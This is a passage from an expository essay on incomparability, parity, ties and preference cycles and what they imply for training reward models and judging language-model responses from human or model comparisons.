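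In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies that we can settle borderline cases of vagueness by decree, but not hard comparisons. If people agree to count a man with very little hair as bald, there is nothing left to find out. But if a developer decrees that completeness counts for 55% of helpfulness, a writer can still ask whether the blunt response is really more helpful. Chang also doubts the gradation argument's assumption that an option can always be improved in smooth steps. A small change to a career may introduce a new consideration, or make the whole worse by upsetting how its parts fit together.

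Her point about decrees is strong when people keep arguing about the same two responses after someone has fixed the weights. A defender of vagueness can answer that they are now arguing about which precise meaning to adopt, and that this can matter a great deal even if no meaning is uniquely correct.

### Incomparability and parity

Raz took the argument at face value. On Raz's account, as Constantinescu describes it in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (2011), two things are incomparable if it is false that the first is better, false that it is worse and false that they are equally good. On this view, none of the three relations holds between the legal and musical careers, and nothing about the comparison is unknown or borderline.

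So the careers are incomparable only if there is no fourth way to compare them. Chang questions this with a story about two people fishing on a river. One comes from a community that recognises only "better" and "worse". When the other says that their fish are equally good, the first assumes that if neither fish is better, they can't be compared. The first person has overlooked equality, and Chang thinks that people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equally good" have overlooked a relation too.

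Her fourth relation is parity. Two items are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang explains it by asking whether the difference in value between two items has a size, and whether it favours one of them:

| Relation | Size of the difference | Favours one item? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | More than zero | Yes |
| Equally good | Zero | No |
| On a par | More than zero | No |
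| Incomparable | No difference exists, not even zero | Does not apply |

Her standard example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Both were creative geniuses, but in such different ways that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Parity also differs from equality because it isn't transitive. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but the blunt response with page numbers can be on a par with the gentle one, and the gentle one on a par with the original blunt one, even though the version with page numbers is better than the original.

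To show that such items are comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, since he is more creative. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable items of such different kinds incomparable. She applies this to each step back up the line and concludes that Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo. One could build a similar line of gentle responses, each emptier than the one before, ending with "Great story!", which is clearly less helpful than the blunt list.

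Critics suspect that the argument exploits vagueness. Removing one grain never seems to stop a pile of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Comparability may also be lost over a series of small changes, even if no single change destroys it. Chang answers that she relies on the principle only for particular cases such as Mozart and Michelangelo, but those are the cases in dispute, so the argument is unlikely to persuade someone who already thinks the two are incomparable.

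Chang thinks a choice between two options can be rational only if some positive relation holds between them. Parity is such a relation and incomparability is not, so either option is justified if the two are on a par. Raz thinks either option is justified even if they are incomparable, because each has good reasons behind it and neither is worse. This dispute matters little for a reward model. Whether two responses are on a par or incomparable, no set of scores can represent how they compare if a slight improvement to one leaves that relation unchanged.

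Derek Parfit offered another explanation. He imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. Neither the first poet nor the novelist is worse than the other. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but not necessarily better than the novelist. Parfit said that the first poet and the novelist are only imprecisely equal. He insisted that this imprecision does not come from vague concepts and would remain even if we knew all the facts.

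Parfit also thought that "better" could be imprecise. Five minutes of ecstasy could be better than ten hours of amusement, but not "precisely 7.6 times better". If he is right, one response can be much better than another even though no number measures how much. So even when responses can be ranked, the gaps between their scores may be more precise than the differences in quality they represent.

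Chang accepts the imprecision but not Parfit's classification. She counts being imprecisely better as a way of being better, as being slightly better is, but denies that being imprecisely equal is a way of being equal. If two things are equal, anything better than one is also better than the other, and this fails for the poets in Parfit's own example. She concludes that he had found a fourth relation, parity. Her logical point seems sound, and it leaves them disagreeing about little except what to call the relation.

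### Can incomplete preferences lead to losses?

Even if some options resist ranking, a rational agent might need to rank them. The usual argument for this is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. Suppose you hold A-plus, the blunt response with page numbers, and prefer it to A, the same response without them. You have no preference between B, the gentle response, and either blunt version, but you don't regard B as equal to them.

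A trader offers you B in exchange for A-plus, and you accept because you don't consider B worse. The trader then offers you A in exchange for B, and you accept for the same reason. You have now swapped A-plus for A, which you consider worse. If you pay the trader a small fee to get A-plus back, the cycle can start again with you slightly poorer.

Someone with a complete and transitive ranking would avoid this loss. If they rank B at least as high as A-plus, and A-plus above A, then they also rank B above A and would refuse the second trade. Johan Gustafsson used an argument of this kind in 2022 to defend completeness as a requirement of rationality, then built on it to defend the other standard conditions, including transitivity.

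*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a reply from Elliott Thornley, which another philosopher, Petersen, later turned into a formal rule. An agent can refuse any option that it likes less than something it has already turned down. You turned down A-plus when you traded it for B, and you like A less than A-plus, so you refuse to trade B for A without having to decide whether B is better than A.

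A drawback of the rule is that two people who both hold B and are both offered A may have to act differently because only one of them once had A-plus. Gustafsson rejects this dependence on the past, holding that what is rational at a given point depends only on the choices and outcomes still ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Thornley's and Petersen's work strongly challenges that principle. Ordinary practice supports this challenge to some extent, since it is not strange to refuse a deal because you recently turned down a better one.

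Broome also asks what the person who loses out did wrong. In his version of the story, Sartre's student stays with his mother on the first day, when a fairly safe route to Britain is open. On the second day only a more dangerous route is left, and he takes it. Broome argues that if staying is definitely neither better nor worse than leaving, each decision was permissible, and the student may have done nothing wrong even though he ended up with a worse option than he could have had. If the comparison is instead vague, at least one of the two decisions was a mistake on every precise meaning of "better". Broome thinks this favors the vagueness view. Chang draws the opposite conclusion, because she thinks people should be free to change direction in hard cases even if they end up somewhat worse off.

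A money pump argument shows at most that an agent should act as if its ranking were complete. The agent could do so by tossing a coin between the blunt and gentle responses and sticking with the result, but this would not make either response more helpful to the writer. The argument therefore can't establish that the responses themselves can be completely ranked by quality. The risk of loss also depends on a series of linked trades, which labellers don't face when they judge unrelated pairs.

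### What a choice reveals

People still make these choices, though. The musician chooses a career, and a labeller with two buttons clicks one. Perhaps the choice reveals a ranking, even if the person says they are torn.

Economists developed this idea as the theory of revealed preference. Wang gives the example of a consumer who buys 3 apples and 4 oranges when 5 apples and 2 oranges would be equally affordable. The theory counts this as a preference for the first bundle. But the theory assumes that the consumer's preferences are complete, so the purchase can't also be evidence that they are.

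Goodman shows which inferences fail if the assumption is false. Suppose Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, and taste is all she cares about. On the standard theory, she must find the pie at least as tasty as the sorbet. If she also likes pie better with whipped cream, we can predict that she will pick pie with cream over sorbet. If the two desserts are on a par for her, neither inference holds. She could pick sorbet over pie with cream tomorrow without having changed her mind or made a mistake.

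A choice can be rational without a prior ranking. Broome gives the example of Buridan's ass, which died in the old philosophical story because it had no reason to prefer one of its options to the other, whereas a rational animal would have eaten. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing something at least as good as every alternative from choosing something that is not worse than any alternative. A labeller who follows the second, more lenient standard can choose the blunt response without regarding it as better than the gentle one or equal to it.

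If a preference is defined as whatever a person picks, every forced choice reveals a preference, but this gives no reason to think that the response a labeller picks is better. Repeated choices are more informative. If a slight improvement to one response barely changes how the votes split, it may be that the two responses can't be ranked.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies this criticism to the data that developers use to train language models. Labellers must generally state a preference and cannot record that two responses are incomparable. According to the paper, forcing such choices can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. For example, a labeller who picks the gentle response over the improved blunt one, and the original blunt one over the gentle one, appears to have contradictory preferences.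 But they may have had no preference in either comparison and picked a response because the task required it.

### What follows for reward models

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from this literature that a reward model, because it gives each response a single number, can't represent a person who finds neither of two options better but doesn't find them equal either. They cite two empirical studies as evidence that people have such incomplete preferences. If so, scores at best approximate what people prefer.

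They accept scores for some kinds of task, but object to applying a score beyond the kind of task it came from. They think people buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework are usually willing to trade one value against another, such as quality against cost or time against comfort. A complete ranking is then a reasonable assumption, and learning scores from people's choices is not a problem in itself. But labellers who judge how well a response follows instructions are rating it as a response of that kind, not judging how good it is for the user's life as a whole.

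This fits Chang's claim that comparisons need a covering consideration, but narrowing the task doesn't always produce a complete ranking. Feedback on one short story is a narrow task, and the blunt and gentle responses may still be on a par in helpfulness to one writer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues exclude tasks that involve sharp practical or moral dilemmas, but Goodman observes that unimportant choices can be hard too, and that there is no obvious way to tell in advance which choices will be hard. A developer therefore can't assume that responses to a minor request can be completely ranked.

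The difference between values and the items that carry them also affects what developers should ask labellers. Suppose a developer trains one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then combines the two. A response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm might be excellent or unacceptable, because nothing relates the units. Yet people can often compare whole responses easily. If a user asks how to build a bomb, a refusal is better for humanity than working instructions. One might conclude that developers should drop the separate scores and ask labellers a single overall question, such as which response is more beneficial to humanity. Labellers would then weigh helpfulness against harm in each case, and developers wouldn't have to rely on a formula that may fail on requests its designer never considered.

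The proposal has an advantage over a fixed formula, since how much harm matters depends on the request. But developers can also avoid a fixed formula by training one reward model on a mixture of helpfulness and harm data, so that it learns from examples how the two trade off in different situations. They could instead keep separate scores and change their weights with the context, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest.

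A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a reliable way to judge what benefits humanity. A labeller can often tell whether feedback on a story is accurate, but will find it far harder to judge whether the blunt or the gentle version is better for humanity, and may choose whichever response they like. If labellers instead answer separate questions about accuracy and kindness, there is at least a record of which response was better on each, and someone can later check how a developer weighed accuracy against kindness.

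Separate scores don't by themselves show which comparisons are hard. A blunt response may score higher on accuracy and a gentle one on kindness, but scores can also split this way when one option is plainly better overall. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which is easy even though each option is better in some respect.

Asking a single overall question can't make an incomplete ranking complete either. The question may change the covering consideration to one that favours a particular response, as it does for the bomb request. But the blunt and gentle responses may also be on a par with respect to the new consideration.

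## Ties, indifference and "cannot say"

A labeller who thinks neither the blunt nor the gentle response is better often still has to choose one, and the training data record that choice as a win. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons. Two responses to a question about Ninette de Valois's career give the same facts about her work in ballet, in a slightly different order. The model judge, GPT-4, scored both 8.5, yet the version of the data prepared for training marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two responses have equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs.

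A reward model that scores two such responses equally gets a penalty of 0.69 for the pair, and it can reduce the penalty only by scoring the chosen response higher. If labellers choose at random in these pairs, the adjustments roughly cancel out over many pairs. But if labellers with no preference tend to click the longer response, the reward model learns to reward length.

Forced choices can also distort group decisions. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, imagines a community choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora like both projects equally. If everyone must name one project and Basel and Cora pick at random, the playground has a one in four chance of winning two votes to one, although nobody prefers it. If Basel and Cora could name both projects, the trees would win.

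### Three readings of an even split

Suppose 100 labellers compare the blunt and gentle responses, and 50 choose each. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Each labeller finds the responses equally good and picks one at random.
- Each labeller finds that the responses can't be ranked and picks one arbitrarily.
- Half the labellers firmly prefer the blunt response and half firmly prefer the gentle one.

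The votes are the same in all three cases, but a developer should respond to each case differently. If everyone finds the responses equally good, either will do, and any small improvement to one should make it the better choice. If labellers firmly disagree, each response will disappoint half the users, and the developer should try to find out which kind of user is asking. If the responses can't be ranked, either is acceptable, but a small improvement to one may not make it the better choice.

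A mixed group can also produce 50 votes for each response, for example if 60 labellers have no preference and split evenly, while 20 firmly prefer one response and 20 firmly prefer the other. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model this mathematically in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. In their model, each person has a set of answers that they would consistently accept after careful thought. Lapses of attention can change the set, and a forced choice then makes the person pick one answer from it. To infer these original sets from the votes, a researcher has to know how often people make mistakes and how they pick when they would accept several answers, and forced choices don't record either.

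Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people to select every answer they find reasonable. They tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. When they chose a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels, it performed 34% worse than the judge their method selected. Rating toxicity differs from comparing responses, although their framework covers both. If a labeller comparing two responses selected both, we would know they had no firm preference, but not whether they found the two equally good or impossible to rank.

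Asking a labeller to repeat the same comparison several times can help to identify firm views, since someone with a firm view should usually make the same choice each time. This is less reliable with language models. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several orderings predicted models' choices on unseen comparisons better than a single Bradley-Terry ranking. A model that picks the blunt response in half its runs may therefore behave as if it switches between an ordering that clearly favours the blunt response and one that clearly favours the gentle one.

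### Fitting one score to each response

Of the three responses to the short story, A-plus is the blunt one with page numbers, A is the same response without them, and B is the gentle one. Suppose labellers choose A-plus over A 90% of the time, but choose B half the time when comparing it with either A-plus or A.

No Bradley-Terry scores fit these results. A and B split evenly, so they must have the same score. Since A-plus beats A 90% of the time, it should also beat B 90% of the time, but it beats B only 50% of the time.

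A fitting program will still return scores. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives A-plus about 0.58, B 0 and A about −0.58. At the best fit, each response's predicted total wins equal its actual total. With 100 comparisons per pair, A-plus won 90 times against A and 50 times against B, 140 in total. The fitted scores predict 76 and 64 wins, which also total 140.

| Comparison | Labellers' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
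|---|---|---|
| A-plus over A | 90% | 76% |
| A-plus over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

So the scores predict a 64% preference for A-plus over B that nobody showed, and they understate the one clear preference in the data.

The scores also depend on which pairs the labellers compared, even when their preferences stay the same. If they compare A-plus with A ten times as often as either other pair, the scores spread out to about 0.98 for A-plus, 0 for B and −0.98 for A, and the predicted preference for A-plus over B rises to 73%. If they never compare A-plus with B, B gets the same score as A, and the model predicts that A-plus beats B 90% of the time. If they never compare A with B, B gets the same score as A-plus, and the model predicts that B beats A 90% of the time.

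Nath and colleagues prove a general version of this result, building on a 2023 argument by Munos and colleagues. If the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores get any pair's win rate wrong, a different mix of comparisons among the same responses would produce different scores. Collecting more votes with the same mix doesn't fix this, because the scores only get closer to the values that best fit that mix.

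No single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the 90%, 50% and 50% pattern, but every labeller could still have a complete ranking of the three responses. Half the labellers might prefer any blunt response to a gentle one, and the other half the reverse, while nearly all agree that page numbers help.

### Models with ties

Developers could add a third button for ties, but they would still have to decide how to count them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains that Arena has counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Under this rule, 100 ties have the same effect as 50 wins for each side, so the scores can't distinguish ties from an even split of wins.

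Other models give ties their own probability. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a response has to be ahead by more than a threshold, η, for a judge to prefer it:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) − η)))

The chance that B beats A has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges can't perceive small differences (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). The model is the same as Bradley-Terry when η is 0.

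Davidson's 1970 model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' chances of winning. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that this model separates two steps. The first determines whether the judge chooses at all, and the second which item they choose, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper's threshold affects both steps at once.

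In both models, ties become less likely as scores move apart. Chen and colleagues set the models so that two responses with equal scores tie half the time. When the scores differ by 2, the chance of a tie falls to 25% in Rao and Kupper's model and 39% in Davidson's.

Neither model fits the short-story example. Suppose 80% of labellers call B tied with A-plus, 80% call it tied with A, and the rest split evenly in each comparison. In both models, equal wins and losses between two outputs imply equal scores, so B must have the same score as A-plus and the same score as A. A-plus and A must then have the same score, even though labellers clearly prefer A-plus.

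A threshold can explain a similar pattern if the remaining votes are slightly uneven. Ignoring noise, suppose A-plus, B and A have values of 0.6, 0 and −0.6, and labellers notice only differences greater than 1. They will prefer A-plus to A, because the gap is 1.2, and call B tied with both. On this explanation, B falls between the two blunt responses, but its distance from each is too small for labellers to notice.

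Near-equality of this kind has two implications that parity does not. First, the few labellers who do choose should tend to prefer A-plus to B, and B to A. Second, noticeable improvements should add up. If a third blunt response is noticeably better than A-plus, it must be more than 2 above A, so B can't be within 1 of both A and the third response. On Chang's account, B could be on a par with all three blunt responses, because parity doesn't require the difference between two items to be small. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) blurs this distinction by equating parity with differences too small to produce a preference. It also lists other reasons why people decline to choose, such as disliking both options or finding both very attractive.

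A statistical model could use a wider threshold for ties between responses of different kinds. Ameli and colleagues did something similar for whole language models after finding that a single tie parameter gave errors above 10% on Arena's ties. Letting the parameter vary between pairs of language models reduced those errors about a hundredfold. A wide enough threshold could make ties between B and both blunt responses likely, but the statistical model would still give B a score, and therefore a place in the ranking. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) points out that Davidson's model has the same limit.

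The assumption that ties indicate closeness also fits Arena's data poorly. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes in which 30% to 40% of comparisons ended in a draw. The gap between two models' ratings had almost no bearing on how often they drew. The prompt mattered more. Draws were about 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results, including draws, by roughly 1% to 3%.

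These ratings describe whole models, so the findings don't rule out a link between draws and how close two particular responses are in quality. For example, a strong and a weak model can both answer an easy question correctly. Tang and colleagues also found that comparisons on the most subjective prompts were less likely than others to end in a draw, and suggest that creative tasks may provoke stronger reactions. Users may therefore seldom declare ties between poems simply because they have strong tastes.

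Ties can still be useful in training, though developers often discard them. Meta, for example, dropped pairs of similar responses for Llama 3. Chen and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs, with one response labelled the winner, made the results worse. Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's avoided this decline, because training then pushed the scores of tied responses together. But these ties were pairs that automatic scoring had placed close together, so they represented near-equality by design. If labellers marked B as tied with both A-plus and A, the same training would push B's score towards both while pushing A-plus and A apart.

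### When judges can decline to choose

Judges differ greatly in how often they declare ties. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people made 13,952 comparisons of arguments and chose a tie 14% to 18% of the time, depending on the aspect of quality. Mistral-7B, a small language model, chose a tie in up to 92% of comparisons when told to reason step by step. Larger models declared fewer ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), the model judge GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties and often missed ties that people had reported. Because of this variation, a judge's tie rate is a poor estimate of how many pairs lack a better response.

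Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how the available answers affect the rankings that researchers infer from models' choices. They asked 24 language models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority, using 16 values and five wordings of the question. In one version, the model had to choose a value. In the other, it could also answer that the two were equally important, or that it depended or the model couldn't decide. Models used one of these extra options in 48% to 100% of their answers when they were available.

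The researchers also gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas, each with two actions that supported different values. They ranked the values by the models' direct answers and by their choices in the dilemmas, leaving out neutral answers. They then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

When models could give neutral answers about the values but had to choose in the dilemmas, the two rankings matched much better than when every choice was forced. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues think this is because neutral answers removed weak preferences from the ranking based on the value questions. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some gave so few definite answers that there was little information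 to base a ranking on.

This shows that forced choices can produce a full ranking from a model that would mostly decline to give one. It is weaker evidence that the values can't be ranked. "It depends" is a sensible answer about privacy and truthfulness when the question describes no situation. The option also combined "it depends" with "I cannot decide", so choosing it could mean either that the question lacked detail or that the values were unrankable. And the study compared values and actions, whereas labellers compare responses.

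Models can also impose an order when the information they have doesn't determine one. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of individual items, then asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. If one bundle contains the person's 1st and 40th choices and the other contains their 2nd and 3rd, the ranking doesn't settle which bundle they prefer, because neither is better item by item.

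With rankings of 50 items, the models imposed an order on such bundles in 80% to 100% of their answers. They almost always chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle had more than 20 items, and they rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Reducing randomness didn't change the result for the two models where the researchers could do so. A judge that behaves this way can produce consistent comparisons without any even splits, even though neither the person nor the question supplied its rule.

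In another task, the models received a list of a person's pairwise preferences and had to say whether that person preferred one item to another. A chain of preferences connected the two items in some pairs but not in others. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered freely, it rarely recognised that a pair was unconnected. When "not enough information to decide" was one of several options, all four models were near-perfect on the unconnected pairs. But on some pairs where the list did contain enough information to answer the question, Claude's accuracy fell from 100% to 33% because it chose that option too often. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS also did worse on these pairs, while Gemini was unaffected.

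The tasks involved missing information about someone's preferences, so they don't test whether models recognise parity between two responses they can read in full. But the results do suggest that a developer who adds a "cannot say" button also has to check how a judge uses it on pairs where the right answer is known.

### A small-improvement test on labellers

A test based on the small-improvement argument might distinguish the three readings of an even split. A search of arXiv preprints since 2025 found no such test on responses to prompts, though older work or work published elsewhere may include one.

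Gerasimou's experiment on consumer choices is a partial model. He showed 138 people 50 menus, each containing two to four pairs of gift cards, and let them select as many pairs as they liked. One menu, chosen at random, then determined their reward. Anyone who had selected everything on it received a random pair from it. Anyone who had selected only some pairs made a final choice, and lost part of a cash payment if they switched to a pair they had not selected. Selecting everything was therefore risky for people who cared which pair they got.

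People selected both options on 16% of the two-option menus. The choices of 100 of the 138 people came reasonably close to a consistent ranking, and 83% of those rankings included at least one tie. Gerasimou interprets multiple selections as indifference, but someone who found two options unrankable might also select both. To test for parity, a study would need to improve one option slightly and see whether people still selected both.

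For the short story, the labellers could be writers who will receive feedback on their own work, so that they have a reason to choose carefully. The test could run as follows:

1. Each writer compares A-plus with A, to check that they consider the page numbers an improvement.
2. The writer compares A with B and can answer that one is more helpful, that they are equally helpful or that they can't be ranked. Writers who don't pick a response then have to choose one.
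3. The writer compares A-plus with B in the same way.
4. The writer repeats the comparisons some weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order.

If the forced choices between A and B split evenly, the three readings predict different results:

| Reading of the even split | Same writer compares A and B again | Writers compare A-plus with B |
|---|---|---|
| Each writer finds them equally good | Often switches | Most choose A-plus |
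| Each writer finds them unrankable | Often switches | Still close to 50:50 |
| Writers hold opposed firm views | Usually repeats the choice | Still close to 50:50 |

Habits could blur these differences, since a writer who can't rank the responses might always choose the shorter one and appear to have a firm view. Writers might also switch because their preferences fluctuate at random around a complete ranking. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses this defence of complete preferences and replies that presentation also shifts preferences systematically. Researchers could vary the length and layout of the feedback to detect such effects. Even then, the test couldn't establish that the responses are on a par, because writers who can't rank them may be uncertain which would help them more, or "helpful" may be vague.

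Researchers would also need many votes, because comparing two kinds of feedback may be harder than spotting the page numbers. Even if the writers do have a single scale, A-plus might beat B only 55% of the time. An 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split at the usual 5% significance level would require nearly 800 independent votes on that comparison. Larger improvements would make any shift easier to detect and would also test the threshold explanation, which predicts that B can't stay tied with a long series of blunt responses, each noticeably better than the last.

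## When judgments run in circles

Even if every comparison has a clear winner, the results may form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can fit a cycle, so it matters how cycles arise, how common they are and whether they show that the responses have no order.

### Two routes to a cycle

Suppose a language model writes three poems for the retirement party. A is the funniest, B is the warmest and C is the shortest. Three labellers rank them as follows:

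| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | A | B | C |
| Labeller 2 | B | C | A |
| Labeller 3 | C | A | B |

Labellers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, labellers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and labellers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each labeller has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The result would be the same if a thousand people held each ranking. Chawla and colleagues trace the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in 1785, and such a cycle is now called a Condorcet cycle.

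A single judge can also produce a cycle. If the three rows of the table rank the poems for humour, warmth and brevity, and the judge picks whichever poem wins on more of them, then A beats B on humour and brevity, B beats C on humour and warmth, and C beats A on warmth and brevity. This rule ignores how large each difference is. If the judge instead gave points for each attribute and added them up, as a rubric does, no cycle could occur, whatever the weights, because totals can always be put in order.

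A judge may also change the standard from one pair to the next. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) gives the example of someone who prefers the first sentence to the second and the second to the third for their grammar, but the third to the first for its fluency. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) similarly builds hundreds of artificial cycles from real responses by switching between ratings such as honesty and helpfulness. In Chang's terms, the covering consideration has changed, so the responses may still have a consistent order on each standard.

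### What Bradley-Terry scores do with a cycle

Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the three labellers' votes gives all three poems the same score. The scores must again predict each poem's actual total of wins. Each poem wins two of three votes against one rival and one of three against the other, so it wins three of its six votes. Equal scores predict 1.5 wins against each rival, which also adds up to three.

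The fitted scores therefore predict an even split on every pair, when the real split is two to one. They would predict the same if each poem beat the next 90% of the time. A strong cycle and complete indifference produce identical scores, and only the gap between predicted and actual win rates distinguishes them. Equal scores give an average training penalty of 0.69 per comparison in both cases. Predicting the true win rates would still give an average of 0.69 for the indifferent labellers, but 0.33 for the 90% cycle.

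The scores come out equal only if labellers compare each pair equally often. If nobody compares C with A, the program scores A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C, and it predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, when C would actually beat A 67% of the time.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) ask when a reward model can represent majority preferences. They require only that whenever more than half of the labellers prefer one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. The gap between the scores doesn't have to match the size of the majority.

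If no vote between two outputs is tied, scores that match every majority preference exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without cycles or ties, majority preference is complete and transitive, which is all that a ranking by scores requires.

Checking for cycles of three is enough, because every longer cycle contains one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C instead, then A, C and D form one. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way.

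A developer can sometimes pick the best response despite a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses beat each other in a circle with majorities of 51% to 54%, and a fourth beats each of them with majorities of 51% to 53%. No set of scores can represent all these majorities, but the fourth response is still the obvious one to show the user. Bradley-Terry scores would also rank it first if labellers compared every pair equally often, because it would have the most wins in total.

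#### Why cycles become near-certain

If three labellers each pick one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues find that about 6% of all the ways to divide a whole population among the six rankings produce a cycle.

The chance of at least one cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, each with its own 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the overall chance is at least 43%. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7%. The true figures are higher because the responses also form many other groups of three.

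Random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to what they call the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A labeller draws the first-place response at random, with probability proportional to its weight, then draws second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Good responses can therefore be much more likely to rank highly. As long as the weights stay within fixed limits and there are at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences, and that developers should model preferences between pairs directly, as Nash learning does.

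#### How much depends on small panels

This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because the Luce model has a single scale built in. A labeller ranks the response they draw first above the one they draw later, and the odds of drawing one response before another are the ratio of their weights. If A has weight 4 and B has weight 2, a labeller ranks A above B with odds of 4 to 2, or 67% of the time. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with each response's score equal to the logarithm of its weight.

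Across the whole population, then, the majority always favours the response with the larger weight, so majorities can't form a cycle. If the weights are all equal, as with random rankings, the population splits evenly on every pair and there are no majorities. The cycles in the theorem come from the votes of a limited panel, which can differ from the population's preferences by chance.

A larger panel makes cycles much less likely when there are only a few responses. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three labellers produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, while a panel of 101 produces one less than 0.1% of the time.

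Large panels help less when there are many responses, because some will be almost equally good. If 1,000 responses all score within 2 points of each other, at least three must be within about 0.006 points of each other. The whole population would split at most 50.15% to 49.85% on any two of those, so even several thousand labellers would order them largely by chance. But getting the order wrong would hardly matter, since the population barely prefers one to another.

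The same reservation applies to a related result from Liu and colleagues, who prove that as the number of responses grows, it becomes rare for one response to beat every other. With three labellers, the probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, even if one response has a larger weight than the rest. In the full population of labellers, however, the response with the largest weight beats all the others.

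A cycle can persist in a panel of any size only if there are groups of people whose tastes differ in a pattern like the one in the table. The Luce model leaves out such groups, and we need data to find out whether users of language models are divided in this way. The theorem also assumes that every labeller can rank all the responses without ties, which is doubtful for the blunt and gentle feedback on a short story.

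### Measuring cycles in model judges

Occasional mistakes are enough to produce cycles. Suppose a judge has a true ranking of three responses but independently gives the wrong verdict on each pair with probability e. A cycle occurs if only the verdict on the best and worst responses is wrong, or if that verdict is right and the other two are wrong. The combined probability is e(1 − e). Cycles therefore occur in about 2% of sets of three responses if the judge errs 2% of the time, 9% if the judge errs 10% of the time, and 25% if the judge tosses a coin.

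Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now well out of date. The judges compared responses to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, within four sets of three language models. Some sets were closely matched and others far apart in ability. The researchers showed the judges each pair of responses in both orders, averaged the results, and counted a tie if the judge's average preference was between 47.5% and 52.5%.

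On this measure, GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. But many of these violations are not cycles. They include cases where A beats B and both tie with C, which is how the two blunt responses and the gentle one compare in the short-story example. Xu and colleagues also report results without the tie rule, so that any lean counts as a preference and nearly all the remaining violations are strict cycles:

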